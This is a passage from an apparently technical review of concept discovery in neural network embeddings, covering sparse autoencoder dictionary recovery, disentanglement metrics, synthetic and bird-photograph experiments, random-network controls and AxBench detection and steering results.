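The new scores are non-negative for every positive λ and non-zero for the same inputs as before. Labradors and poodles share the direction p, so we can find p where their planes meet. But c never occurs without p, and we can't tell how much of p to subtract from c. An analyst could therefore identify every picture of a labrador correctly and still not know how much "labrador" contributed to a prediction. For example, if both class weights are 1 and a labrador has the scores a = b = 1, each concept contributes 1 to the logit. With λ = 0.5, "dog" contributes 1.5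 and "labrador" 0.5.

### Whether training finds the true dictionary

A theorem about the best dictionary is useful only if the training objective matches the one in the theorem and training comes close to the optimum. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study both conditions for concepts so rare that two almost never occur together. The reconstruction error then depends almost entirely on inputs with a single concept. They prove that this error is zero whenever the autoencoder correctly reconstructs each concept's encoding direction, which it can do without having an atom for any of the concepts.

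For example, let four concepts have the encoding directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let the atoms be the four directions halfway between them. If the encoder uses the atoms as reading vectors, the embedding (1, 0) has the scores 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71 before ReLU. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the two remaining atoms, weighted by their scores, add up to exactly (1, 0). The same happens for the other three concepts, so the reconstruction error is zero although no atom matches a concept. Tang and colleagues observed a rotated solution of this kind in a synthetic test with four concepts. In this example, an L1 penalty or a limit of one active atom would rule the solution out.

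Training can also stop before it reaches the lowest error. For example, an autoencoder might have to represent two perpendicular concepts with two atoms, only one of which may be active at a time. If the first atom responds to both concepts and always reconstructs (½, ½), while the second never becomes active, the total squared error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces this error, and the second atom receives no gradient because its score is always zero. This helps explain why researchers often restart inactive atoms during training. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some atoms to concept directions, which helps the autoencoder find the others but requires knowing some concepts in advance.

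Theorems showing that training recovers concepts need strong assumptions. Dorrell reports that Cui and colleagues (2026) prove that autoencoders recover extremely sparse concepts if no two encoding directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this condition, so an embedding with 768 coordinates could hold no more than 1,536 such concepts. Choi and colleagues cite an older theorem about methods that alternate between finding the best sparse codes and updating the dictionary. Given enough data, these methods recover both the dictionary and the codes if they start close enough to the true dictionary.

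This theorem does not cover ordinary autoencoders, because their encoders only approximate the best codes. Choi and colleagues therefore return to the older approach of searching for the best code for each embedding throughout training. They use an L1 penalty to choose the active atoms, then recompute those atoms' scores without the penalty, because it makes them too small. Like Nelson and colleagues, they also penalise similarity between atoms that are active together. They still start without knowing where the true atoms are, so the theorem does not guarantee that their method will find them.

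## Experiments where the true concepts are known

The theorems describe what a method finds with exact gradients or unlimited data. To test what it finds in practice, researchers choose the components, generate images or embeddings from them, and compare the discovered concepts with those components. These experiments can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold and how quickly recovery declines when they fail, but not whether the embeddings of a network trained on natural data meet those assumptions.

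### Measuring recovery

Leemann and colleagues mainly report the DCI score, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a model to predict each true component from the discovered concept scores, and record how important each concept is for each prediction. For concept i, let pᵢₖ be its importance for component k, divided by its total importance for all K components. The concept's score is

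1 + (Σ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ) / log K,

where the sum runs over the components. A concept that helps to predict only one component scores 1, and a concept that is equally useful for all of them scores 0. The DCI score of a method is a weighted average over its concepts.

Intermediate DCI scores are easy to misread. With six components, a concept that mixes two of them evenly still scores 0.61. If four concepts are perfect and the other two are even mixtures of floor and wall colour, the average is 0.87, although the method has not separated the two colours at all. A small difference in DCI can therefore reflect a large difference in how well a method separates the pair of components under test.

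The mutual information gap (MIG) instead measures a gap for each component. It takes the two concepts that carry the most information about the component, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the component's entropy. MIG is the average of these gaps over all components. If two concepts both follow object size and nothing else, each gets a perfect DCI score, but the gap for object size is zero.

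Correlated data would distort these measures. If floor and wall colour usually occur in fixed pairs, a concept that follows only floor colour also helps predict wall colour, so it would get a lower DCI score despite being correct. Leemann and colleagues therefore train the encoders and run the discovery methods on correlated scenes, but compute the scores on scenes whose components vary independently.

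For large dictionaries, Choi and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to match learned atoms one-to-one with true atoms so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The average cosine similarity of the matched pairs is the decoder cosine similarity (DCS). Suppose learned atom A has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with true atoms 1 and 2, and learned atom B has 0.7 and 0.1. Taking the most similar pair first would match A with 1 and B with 2, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm matches A with 2 and B with 1, for a DCS of 0.75.

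The mean coefficient correlation (MCC) uses the same matching. It correlates the scores of each matched pair of atoms across embeddings, then averages these correlations over the pairs. We need both measures because two autoencoders can share a dictionary and still activate different atoms, as Nelson and colleagues proved.

Even a dictionary of random atoms has a DCS above zero, because some atom will be slightly similar to any given direction by chance. In 768 dimensions, the most similar of 12,288 random atoms typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with that direction.

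### Bars with exact gradients

Leemann and colleagues first checked their two theorems on images simple enough that their derivatives can be calculated by hand. FourBars contains greyscale images of four bars, three of which change from black to white while the fourth moves up and down. No pixel depends on more than one component, as disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) requires. But all the effects have the same strength, so the images violate the extra condition of independent mechanism analysis (IMA), that gradient lengths change by different factors from one image to another.

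ColorBar shows a single bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position. The effects of these changes overlap, which violates DMA's condition, but they are orthogonal and differ in strength, as IMA requires.

The researchers used the formula of each data set's generator to derive a faithful encoder, then mixed the encoder's coordinates with a random matrix. The closed-form solutions performed as expected from the proofs. Only DMA recovered the components on FourBars, with a perfect DCI of 1, and only IMA succeeded on ColorBar. Gradient descent gave the same pattern, although IMA converged more slowly.

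This confirms that each method fails when the images violate its conditions. It does not test the assumption that the encoder is faithful, because these encoders were faithful by construction.

To compare the methods on equal terms, Leemann and colleagues varied the strength of the effects in FourBars until the images met the conditions of both theorems. After 500 steps of gradient descent on exact gradients, both methods had a DCI above 0.9. In the noise test, which used the same images, DMA did slightly better than IMA. Since both theorems apply to these images, DMA's lead must come from the optimisation.

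### Trained autoencoders and correlated scenes

The next experiments use trained encoders and Shapes3D, the rendered scenes with six components. Their design comes from Träuble and colleagues (2021), who showed in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that autoencoders built to separate components fail if even two components are correlated. With both components scaled to run from 0 to 1, scenes appear with a probability proportional to

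exp(−(z₁ − z₂)² / 2s²).

The two values agree more closely as s gets smaller. If the components would otherwise be uniform, s = 0.4 gives a correlation of about 0.4, and s = 0.2 gives about 0.77. The remaining components stay uniform and independent.

Leemann and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder (BetaVAE, FactorVAE, BetaTCVAE and DipVAE) whose training objectives encourage each coordinate to represent one component. They used three correlated pairs with s = 0.4 and trained five encoders for each combination of autoencoder type and pair. They compared the discovery methods with the encoder's own axes, treating each coordinate as a concept. The table gives the average DCI when floor and wall colour are correlated.

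| Encoder | Own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DipVAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

In all but one case, DMA also scored highest for the other two pairs, orientation with wall colour and orientation with size. The exception was FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, where the encoder's own axes scored 0.712 and DMA scored 0.556.

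PCA gave worse results than the encoder's own axes in all twelve cases. The drop was largest for DipVAE, probably because its training pushes the coordinates towards equal variances, and PCA cannot find the right axes when variances are equal.

DMA won eleven of the twelve comparisons, but in four of those wins its advantage over the encoder's own axes is smaller than the combined standard error of the two averages, so its lead there is uncertain. All methods used the same encoders, so comparing the results encoder by encoder might give a clearer answer. The largest gain, 29% for BetaVAE, is also partly due to a weak baseline. The researchers chose the training settings separately for each correlation strength, and under the stronger correlation of s = 0.2, BetaVAE's own axes scored 0.666, compared with 0.645 for DMA with plain gradients.

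The results also depend on the measure. By the MIG, DMA was best in nine of the twelve cases, but it did worse than FactorVAE's own axes for all three pairs. The improvements were larger when Leemann and colleagues computed the DCI for the correlated floor and wall colours alone. DMA raised BetaVAE's score from 0.58 to 0.87, and IMA raised BetaTCVAE's from 0.59 to 0.88. Most of the benefit is therefore in separating the correlated pair, as the theorems predict.

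None of the average scores is close to 1. Leemann and colleagues attribute this to components that the encoders store non-linearly, which no linear method can separate completely. The scenes also violate the conditions of both theorems to some extent. For example, the object's colour, shape and size all affect the same pixels.

DMA mostly kept its lead when optimisation was cut from 20,000 steps to 8,000, which made it about as fast as PCA or ICA. It was still best in ten of the twelve cases, but for BetaVAE with correlated colours its score fell to 0.472, below that of the encoder's own axes, and varied much more between encoders.

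In another test, Leemann and colleagues drew all six components from a Gaussian distribution, so ICA's guarantee did not apply, and gradually raised the correlation between floor and wall colour. The scores of BetaVAE's own axes and ICA fell once the correlation passed 0.5. DMA and IMA scored about 0.145 higher on average than the encoder's own axes up to a correlation of 0.85, but this advantage disappeared at higher correlations. The researchers suspect that the encoder had merged the two colours into one direction, in which case no later analysis could separate them. DMA and IMA also kept their advantage as the researchers added more pairs of components with correlations of about 0.7, until every component was correlated with another.

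### A classifier's embedding

An autoencoder must keep enough information to rebuild an image, but a classifier can discard whatever the classes do not depend on. Leemann and colleagues trained a network with a six-dimensional embedding to sort Shapes3D scenes into eight classes. A decision tree assigned the classes from four binary properties: object colour, wall colour, object shape (cube or cylinder) and the direction the object faced (left or right). The researchers assigned some labels at random near the boundaries between the values. They then looked for four concepts and varied the correlation between two colours.

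| Method | s = 0.1 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.2 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own axes | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.309 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| IMA | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| DMA | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

Without correlation, ICA did far better than any other method. Training had gathered the embeddings into clusters, so their distribution was far from Gaussian, as ICA's theorem requires. At s = 0.2, ICA's score fell to less than half, and DMA scored highest. However, PCA's score there is within one standard error of DMA's, so the evidence that DMA beats ICA is much stronger than the evidence that it beats PCA.

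ICA improved again at the strongest correlation. Leemann and colleagues explain that when two properties almost always agree, they behave like one, which leaves three nearly independent components.

DMA's scores are low in absolute terms. A concept that mixes two of the four components evenly scores 0.5, and DMA's concepts were on average less pure than that. DMA scored lowest when there was no correlation, so correlation cannot be the reason. The object's colour, shape and orientation change many of the same pixels, which violates disjointness. The theorem also does not cover a search for four concepts in six coordinates. The encoder may respond to input changes that no component causes, though the researchers did not measure this. An analyst trying to explain a classifier would face the same difficulties.

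### Photographs of a robot arm

MPI3D-real consists of photographs of a robot arm holding objects of different shapes and colours. The researchers who built the data set controlled every component, so the true values are known, but the light, shadows and camera noise are real. Leemann and colleagues repeated the autoencoder experiment on this data set with three new correlated pairs.

The gains largely disappeared. DMA improved on the encoder's own axes in only five of the twelve cases and scored best in three, all for DipVAE. When background and object colour were correlated, BetaTCVAE's own axes scored 0.383 and DMA 0.327. IMA did better than DMA for BetaVAE, improving on the encoder's own axes by 0.015 to 0.072. No method reached a DCI of 0.4 for any encoder.

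Leemann and colleagues attribute the poor results to the encoders. The autoencoders reconstructed the large areas of the photographs well, but the arm and the object came out blurred, even after longer training. The embeddings may therefore lack some components entirely, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether disjointness is a good approximation for photographs. A better test would need an encoder shown to store all the components of these scenes.

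### A separate search for each code

Experiments on sparse autoencoders usually generate embeddings directly, without images. Researchers draw a set of true atoms, add up a few of them weighted by random scores, and treat the sum as an embedding. The linear model then holds exactly, so these experiments test only how well the autoencoder learns the dictionary.

Choi and colleagues used such data to test their method without an encoder, which they call Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). For every embedding, it solves an optimisation problem:

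minimise ½‖e − b − Vᵀz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over all z ≥ 0,

where V is the dictionary and b an offset. It uses an algorithm called FISTA, which starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← max(0, z + ηV(e − b − Vᵀz) − ηλ).

The expression in the inner brackets is the part of the embedding that the current code does not reconstruct. Each step raises the scores of atoms that point towards this remainder, lowers the others, and subtracts a small penalty. The step size η depends on the dictionary. FISTA adds a momentum term to converge faster.

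Repeating the update helps because later updates can subtract what the first atom already explains, while a single pass has to score both atoms at once. For example, if two unit-length atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the embedding equals the first atom, its inner products with the atoms are 1 and 0.6. An encoder that used the atoms as reading vectors would therefore give the absent second concept a high score. Without the penalty and momentum, and with η = 0.625, the repeated updates give (0.63, 0.38), then (0.72, 0.28), and approach the correct code (1, 0).

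A training step of ConSDL consists of four operations:

1. Run FISTA on each embedding to select the active atoms.
2. Repeat similar updates for the active atoms only, without the penalty λ.
3. For each active atom, find the most similar atom that is active on the same embedding, and add a penalty if their cosine similarity exceeds a chosen margin.
4. Hold the codes fixed, adjust the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error and the similarity penalty, and rescale the atoms to length one.

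The search makes ConSDL slow to train. On embeddings from a small language model, training took eight to ten times as long per token as it did for a TopK autoencoder.

### Recovery in sixteen synthetic settings

Choi and colleagues generated embeddings with 768 coordinates and an average of 60 active atoms. They varied the number of true atoms from 3,072 to 12,288 and used four distributions of atom frequencies, from equal to very unequal, which gives 16 settings. For each setting, they generated a million embeddings and trained every method three times.

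When concepts occurred equally often, TopK autoencoders recovered a small dictionary almost perfectly and a large one hardly at all. The older design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, kept working at larger sizes than TopK did but also failed at the largest. The table also includes results from keeping each learned dictionary and replacing the encoder's codes with codes from 50 steps of FISTA.

| Autoencoder | True atoms | Dictionary (DCS) | Encoder's codes (MCC) | Codes from FISTA (MCC) |
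|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

The difference between the last two columns is the amortisation gap. "Amortised" means that the autoencoder trains an encoder once to produce the codes, instead of running a new search for each input. The gap is large when the dictionary is good, so an analyst with an accurate dictionary could get much better codes without any retraining. If the dictionary is bad, better codes do not help, because there is no correct atom to select.

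A DCS of 0.181 is barely above the 0.14 or so that we would expect from random directions. This autoencoder still explained 40% of the variance of the embeddings, so an analyst who looked only at reconstruction would think it mediocre and miss that it had found almost none of the concepts.

ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the embeddings contained enough information to determine the dictionary. The autoencoders therefore failed because of how they learn, and a proof of identifiability would not have prevented the failure.

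In the small dictionaries, recovery declined as frequencies became more unequal. But with 12,288 atoms, the TopK autoencoder's DCS rose from 0.181 with equal frequencies to 0.356 with the most unequal ones. Choi and colleagues summarise the overall effect as a decline. The rise fits Peng and colleagues' principle that a dictionary recovers common concepts first, since no atom is common enough to stand out when all are equally rare.

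The theorems also don't cover the settings with the most unequal atom frequencies. Under the formula that sets these frequencies, the six most common of the 12,288 atoms are active in every embedding, while the rarest is active in about one in 2,000. Any two embeddings therefore share at least six atoms, but Nelson and colleagues require some pairs to share at most one. ConSDL's success suggests that this requirement is stricter than necessary.

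These results come from the developers of ConSDL, who chose its penalty λ separately for each setting so that the number of active atoms was comparable across methods. They gave the competing methods a similar advantage, for example by trying three values of k for TopK and reporting the best. With real embeddings, nobody knows the true number of active atoms, so λ could not be tuned this way.

### Wrong dictionaries and unfamiliar combinations

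Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources of error more completely in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* by also testing the true dictionary. They studied combinations of concepts that never occur during training. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. An encoder can learn to rely on which concepts usually occur together, which causes errors when the combinations change. A search that starts from scratch for each embedding does not depend on the training combinations, provided the dictionary is right.

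| Dictionary | Codes | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by a sparse autoencoder | Its encoder | Poor recovery |
| Learned by a sparse autoencoder | FISTA | The gap remains |
| Learned by alternating FISTA and dictionary updates | FISTA | Better dictionaries with few concepts, failure with many |
| True | FISTA | Almost perfect at every size tested |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle, since autoencoders learn atoms that point in substantially wrong directions. This agrees with the table from Choi and colleagues, in which FISTA improved the codes only when the dictionary was already good.

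The alternating method, DL-FISTA, resembles ConSDL without the refitting step and similarity penalty. The two groups' results suggest that these additions account for the difference in performance on large dictionaries, but there is no direct comparison. Choi and colleagues tried to reproduce DL-FISTA, could not get stable results, and left it out of their experiments.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also explain why a linear probe can fail even when the embedding is an exact linear mixture of the concepts. For example, three concepts might have the encoding directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), with only one active at a time. A probe for the third concept should be negative at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where that concept is absent. A linear probe's value at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is the average of those two values, so it is also negative. But at (0.5, 0.5) the third concept is active, with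 a score of 0.71. No linear probe can therefore detect this concept reliably, even with unlimited labels, whereas a search for the single atom that rebuilds the embedding finds it immediately.

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the researchers estimate that a non-linear search needs about 920 coordinates and a linear readout about 20,000. The formulas omit constant factors, so only the contrast between the two estimates is meaningful. A typical language model has about 4,000 coordinates, which is between the two.

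Per-input search was also tested on embeddings from language models, where labels were available but the true components were unknown. In Gemma-2-2B, it gave better classifiers than TopK autoencoders on all eight data sets. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method that beat a probe on the raw embeddings.

### Why synthetic studies disagree

Song and colleagues (2025) reported that sparse autoencoders recover synthetic dictionaries well, but other researchers have reported serious failures. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes synthetic experiments in which autoencoders reconstructed embeddings well without recovering the true features.

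Choi and colleagues' results suggest how studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same method. A TopK autoencoder appears to work when tested with 3,072 equally common atoms but not with 12,288. The result can also depend on the number of active atoms, the amount of training data and whether the test uses familiar or new combinations. The measure matters too, since an autoencoder may succeed when judged by reconstruction but fail when judged by matching atoms. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their settings is closest to the embeddings of a real network.

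*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes an experiment that needs no true features. It compares ordinary autoencoders for language models with baselines that keep some of their parameters frozen at random values. The baselines matched the trained autoencoders in reconstruction, interpretability of the atoms, predicting labels from a few atoms, and changing the network's behaviour through the atoms (causal editing). An autoencoder can therefore pass all of these tests without having learned meaningful directions. The paper hypothesizes that a large random dictionary contains some useful atoms for every input, and that the encoder learns to select them.

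### Assumptions built into the synthetic data

Most of these dictionary experiments simplify in two ways. The true atoms point in random directions, so they are nearly perpendicular, which makes the codes easier to identify. The atoms also activate independently of each other. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists this independence as a limitation of its main synthetic experiments, and all 16 settings in Choi and colleagues' study share it. Real concepts imply and exclude each other. For example, "labrador" implies "dog", and a synthetic setting with independent atoms cannot show whether a method would merge the two.

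Choi and colleagues found that, across methods and settings, agreement between independent runs correlated strongly with recovery (0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes). Analysts can measure agreement without knowing the true concepts, so it might serve as a substitute for recovery on real embeddings. But the limitation above applies here too. The relationship could be weaker for concepts that imply each other, because every run may return the same merged atom.

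## Tests against human labels and the network's behaviour

Nobody knows the true components of natural data, so researchers compare discovered concepts with human annotations, ask people whether they recognise the concepts, or change the network's activations along a concept direction and observe the output. A direction can pass any of these tests without matching a true component.

### Bird photographs with annotated attributes

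Leemann and colleagues tested their methods on a ResNet50 with a 512-coordinate embedding, trained to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs. The data set also describes each species by 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They looked for 30 concept directions with each method. They treated the positive and negative scores along each direction as two concepts, because the low end of a "black" direction may correspond to a separate attribute, "white".

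For each concept, they averaged its scores over the photographs of each species, computed the rank correlation between these averages and every attribute across the 200 species, and kept the highest correlation. The table gives the mean of these correlations for the best 1, 10 and 30 concepts, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Best concept | Best 10 | Best 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
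| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.535 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.527 |
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.390 |

For 30 concepts, DMA scores 0.014 higher than ConceptSHAP, only slightly more than the 0.011 by which DMA's score varied between runs. PCA has the best single concept, and its best ten match the attributes about as well as the best ten from IMA and ConceptSHAP. Its other 20 average only 0.36, compared with 0.53 for DMA, so the choice of method matters mainly for concepts outside the best ten.

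Taking the best of 312 attributes raises every score. With 200 species, the rank correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically within about 0.07 of zero, but the highest of 312 such correlations would be about 0.2. Random directions in the embedding probably score higher than that, because they mix real properties of the birds. Leemann and colleagues also tested random directions. Their table omits the result, but they write that PCA and ICA were "not much better than the random baseline". Random directions may therefore achieve much of DMA's score of 0.559.

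The scores are also too low to show that a direction represents a single attribute. An even mixture of two independent, normally distributed attributes would have a rank correlation of about 0.69 with each. Leemann and colleagues suggest that somewhat arbitrary annotations lower the correlations, which would affect correct concepts as well. Their matching rule also lets several concepts match the same attribute, so a high mean does not imply that a method found 30 different attributes.

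Finally, the attributes describe only the birds. ACE often returned background concepts, which can match an attribute only indirectly, for example if white birds tend to appear over water. But a classifier may well use the background, as ResNet50 did when it misclassified a traffic light as a jack-o'-lantern. When concepts are compared with annotations, a method gets no credit for finding cues that the annotators left out, although finding such cues is a main reason to use discovery methods. Leemann and colleagues call their analysis an initial attempt and ask for a better benchmark.

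### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people clusters of image segments from ACE. When asked to find the odd one out among six images, participants almost always succeeded, about as often as with hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, just over half on average chose the same word or a synonym.

The odd-one-out task tests whether the images in a cluster resemble each other. ACE selects segments with similar embeddings, so some resemblance is almost guaranteed. If two components always occur together, the images will look alike, and participants will see a single coherent concept.

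CRAFT instead tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. Its explanations significantly improved predictions in two of three scenarios. This test is closer to what analysts want from an explanation, but a mixed concept can also help people predict. Someone who has learned that the classifier responds to "jack-o'-lantern at night" will usually predict correctly as long as the test images contain few jack-o'-lanterns in daylight.

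Concepts that are faithful to the network are not always the easiest for people to recognise. In the comparison behind ICE, PCA preserved the classifier's predictions best, but people understood the concepts from NMF better. There is some evidence that recovery helps understanding. Leemann and colleagues cite a study of generative models by Ross and colleagues (2021), in which users' understanding was strongly linked to how well the model separated its components.

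Even when people agree that a concept is coherent, they can give it the wrong name. In the jack-o'-lantern example, the original explanation used single units of ResNet50's last layer as concepts, and an automatic procedure described the decisive unit as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires". Leemann and colleagues noticed that the unit responded to very dark images and renamed it "darkness" for their example. Photographs of candles are often dark, so the images that activate the unit most strongly fit both names. Deciding between them would require testing the unit on dark photographs without flames and bright photographs with flames.

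Researchers can also score the names that a language model gives to atoms. In the procedure Peng and colleagues describe, a language model marks which texts contain the named concept, and the score measures how well these marks agree with the atom's activations. A high score means that the name predicts when the atom is active on texts like those tested. The name may not predict this on other kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT changed with the data set used to interpret it.

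### Controls with random networks and random autoencoders

Researchers can also check whether a test gives good scores to concepts that cannot reflect anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

A plausible explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Each word still gets its own vector, and texts that share words still produce related activations. An autoencoder can therefore find an atom for texts about Byzantium in a network that has learned nothing about history. The control shows that an interpretable atom is not evidence that training created the concept. Reizinger and colleagues found that a linear decoder can detect darkness in an untrained image network, which supports the same conclusion.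 The atoms may still be meaningful, because they may correspond to real components of the texts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a different control. It compares fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones, both on a trained language model, to test what training the autoencoder adds. Researchers need both controls because an autoencoder could beat the partly random ones and still describe only the structure of the input.

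### Detecting and steering known concepts

Two practical tasks, detection and steering, have become common tests of concept discovery methods in language models. Detection means deciding whether a text contains a given concept, and steering means changing the model's activations so that its output contains the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on both tasks, using two sizes of Gemma 2.

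The 500 concepts came from published descriptions of the atoms in GemmaScope, so each concept should have had an atom of its own. For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The test texts also included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
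| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, atom chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, atom chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any rating gives 0.

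The two rows for sparse autoencoders separate errors in the descriptions from errors in the atoms. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published descriptions and chose the atom that best separated the labelled texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder usually had an atom that could detect the concept, but often a different atom had the matching description. They note that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract meanings. However, choosing better detectors did not improve steering.

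The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. This is probably because a probe learns a reading direction, while steering requires an encoding direction, which the difference of means estimates. Wu and colleagues gave all these vectors the same length and tuned the steering strength separately for each concept, so the gap must come mainly from the directions.

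Detection was easier than it looks, since counting words alone gave a score of 0.914, higher than the published atoms. The training texts also contained an accidental cue, because another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote those without it. A supervised method could therefore partly learn to recognise which model wrote a text. The hard cases limit this advantage because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. But the cue may also have affected the choice of atoms, since an atom that responds to GPT-4o mini's style would separate the labelled texts without being useful for steering towards the concept.

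A larger test of detection, by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), avoids some of these problems. Peng and colleagues report that it covers 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's codes did not outperform classifiers trained directly on Gemma's activations, even with few examples, noisy labels or very unequal classes. Peng and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's codes cannot contain more information about a text than the activations it computes them from. Sparse codes could still have made that information easier to learn from a few examples, but these results are evidence against this.

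### Better labels for the same atoms

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimates sparse autoencoders because of the descriptions of their atoms. They labelled GemmaScope atoms using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each atom, they measured the share of a post's words on which it was active, and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. After excluding rare tags and atoms with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs of atom and tag per forum.

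To steer, they fixed the atom's score at a chosen value α and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct. If the atom v originally had the score z, this replaces the embedding e by

e + (α − z)v.

With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA result from AxBench on several forums. Prompting still worked better. The method also worked at an earlier layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used for tuning, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the results.

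Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than a typical automatic description. To allow for this, Jørgensen and Hansen compared the ratings for containing the concept and found that steering now scored almost as high as prompting, a narrowing of the gap that easier concepts alone would not explain.

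They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they tuned it for each feature. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the best strength for each concept separately, so tuning the strength is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Another difference between the studies is that AxBench tests each method on every concept in a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the atoms and keep only those with a good match. Their result shows that some atoms steer reliably towards what their labels describe, but an engineer who needs to control a particular behaviour may find no such atom for it.

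Both studies use a language model to judge answers. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the model gave some answers a zero for the concept even though they matched it or came close. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates were more generous than the model on some ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the model's ratings favoured one steering method over another.

### Why steering does not identify a component

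Successful steering shows that moving along an atom's direction changes the output. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it can also confirm the atom's true label, because an intervention tests causation rather than correlation. But moving along many directions that match no component would also change the output.

Suppose an output word has the weight vector w in a linear final layer. Adding αv to the embedding changes the word's logit by α(w · v), which is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to w. Almost any direction will therefore raise the logit if we choose the right sign and a large enough α. The instruction and fluency ratings in AxBench limit how large α can be, but they do not rule out mixtures. If v is the sum of the encoding directions for "Golden Gate Bridge" and "fog", the answers will mention both. The mixture can still get full marks, because the judge checks for the bridge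 without checking that fog is absent.

Steering can also produce effects that never occur on real inputs. For example, a later layer might compute max(0, e₂ − 5), where e₂ is the second coordinate of the embedding and lies between 0 and 1 for every real text. The result is then zero for every real text, so e₂ does not affect the output. Adding 10 to e₂ raises the result to at least 5, which may change the output completely. Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, set atom scores to values between 100 and 575 at every position in the text, including positions where the atom would normally be inactive.

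Removing a concept is a better test of whether the network normally uses it. In the example, replacing e₂ with its average would not change the output. But removal can miss a concept the network uses, because the network may store the same information twice and use the second copy when we delete the first.

A direction can also match a component perfectly and still fail to steer the network, for example when the class weights are perpendicular to the direction. In a language model, an atom may represent that the text so far mentions a bridge without making the model more likely to write about bridges. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore excluded atoms with little effect on the output, using a measure by Arad and colleagues (2025). Steering was only modestly worse without this filter, so in their data most atoms that detected a topic well also influenced the output. This result is encouraging for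 the use of sparse autoencoders, but it covers only selected atoms in one model family.

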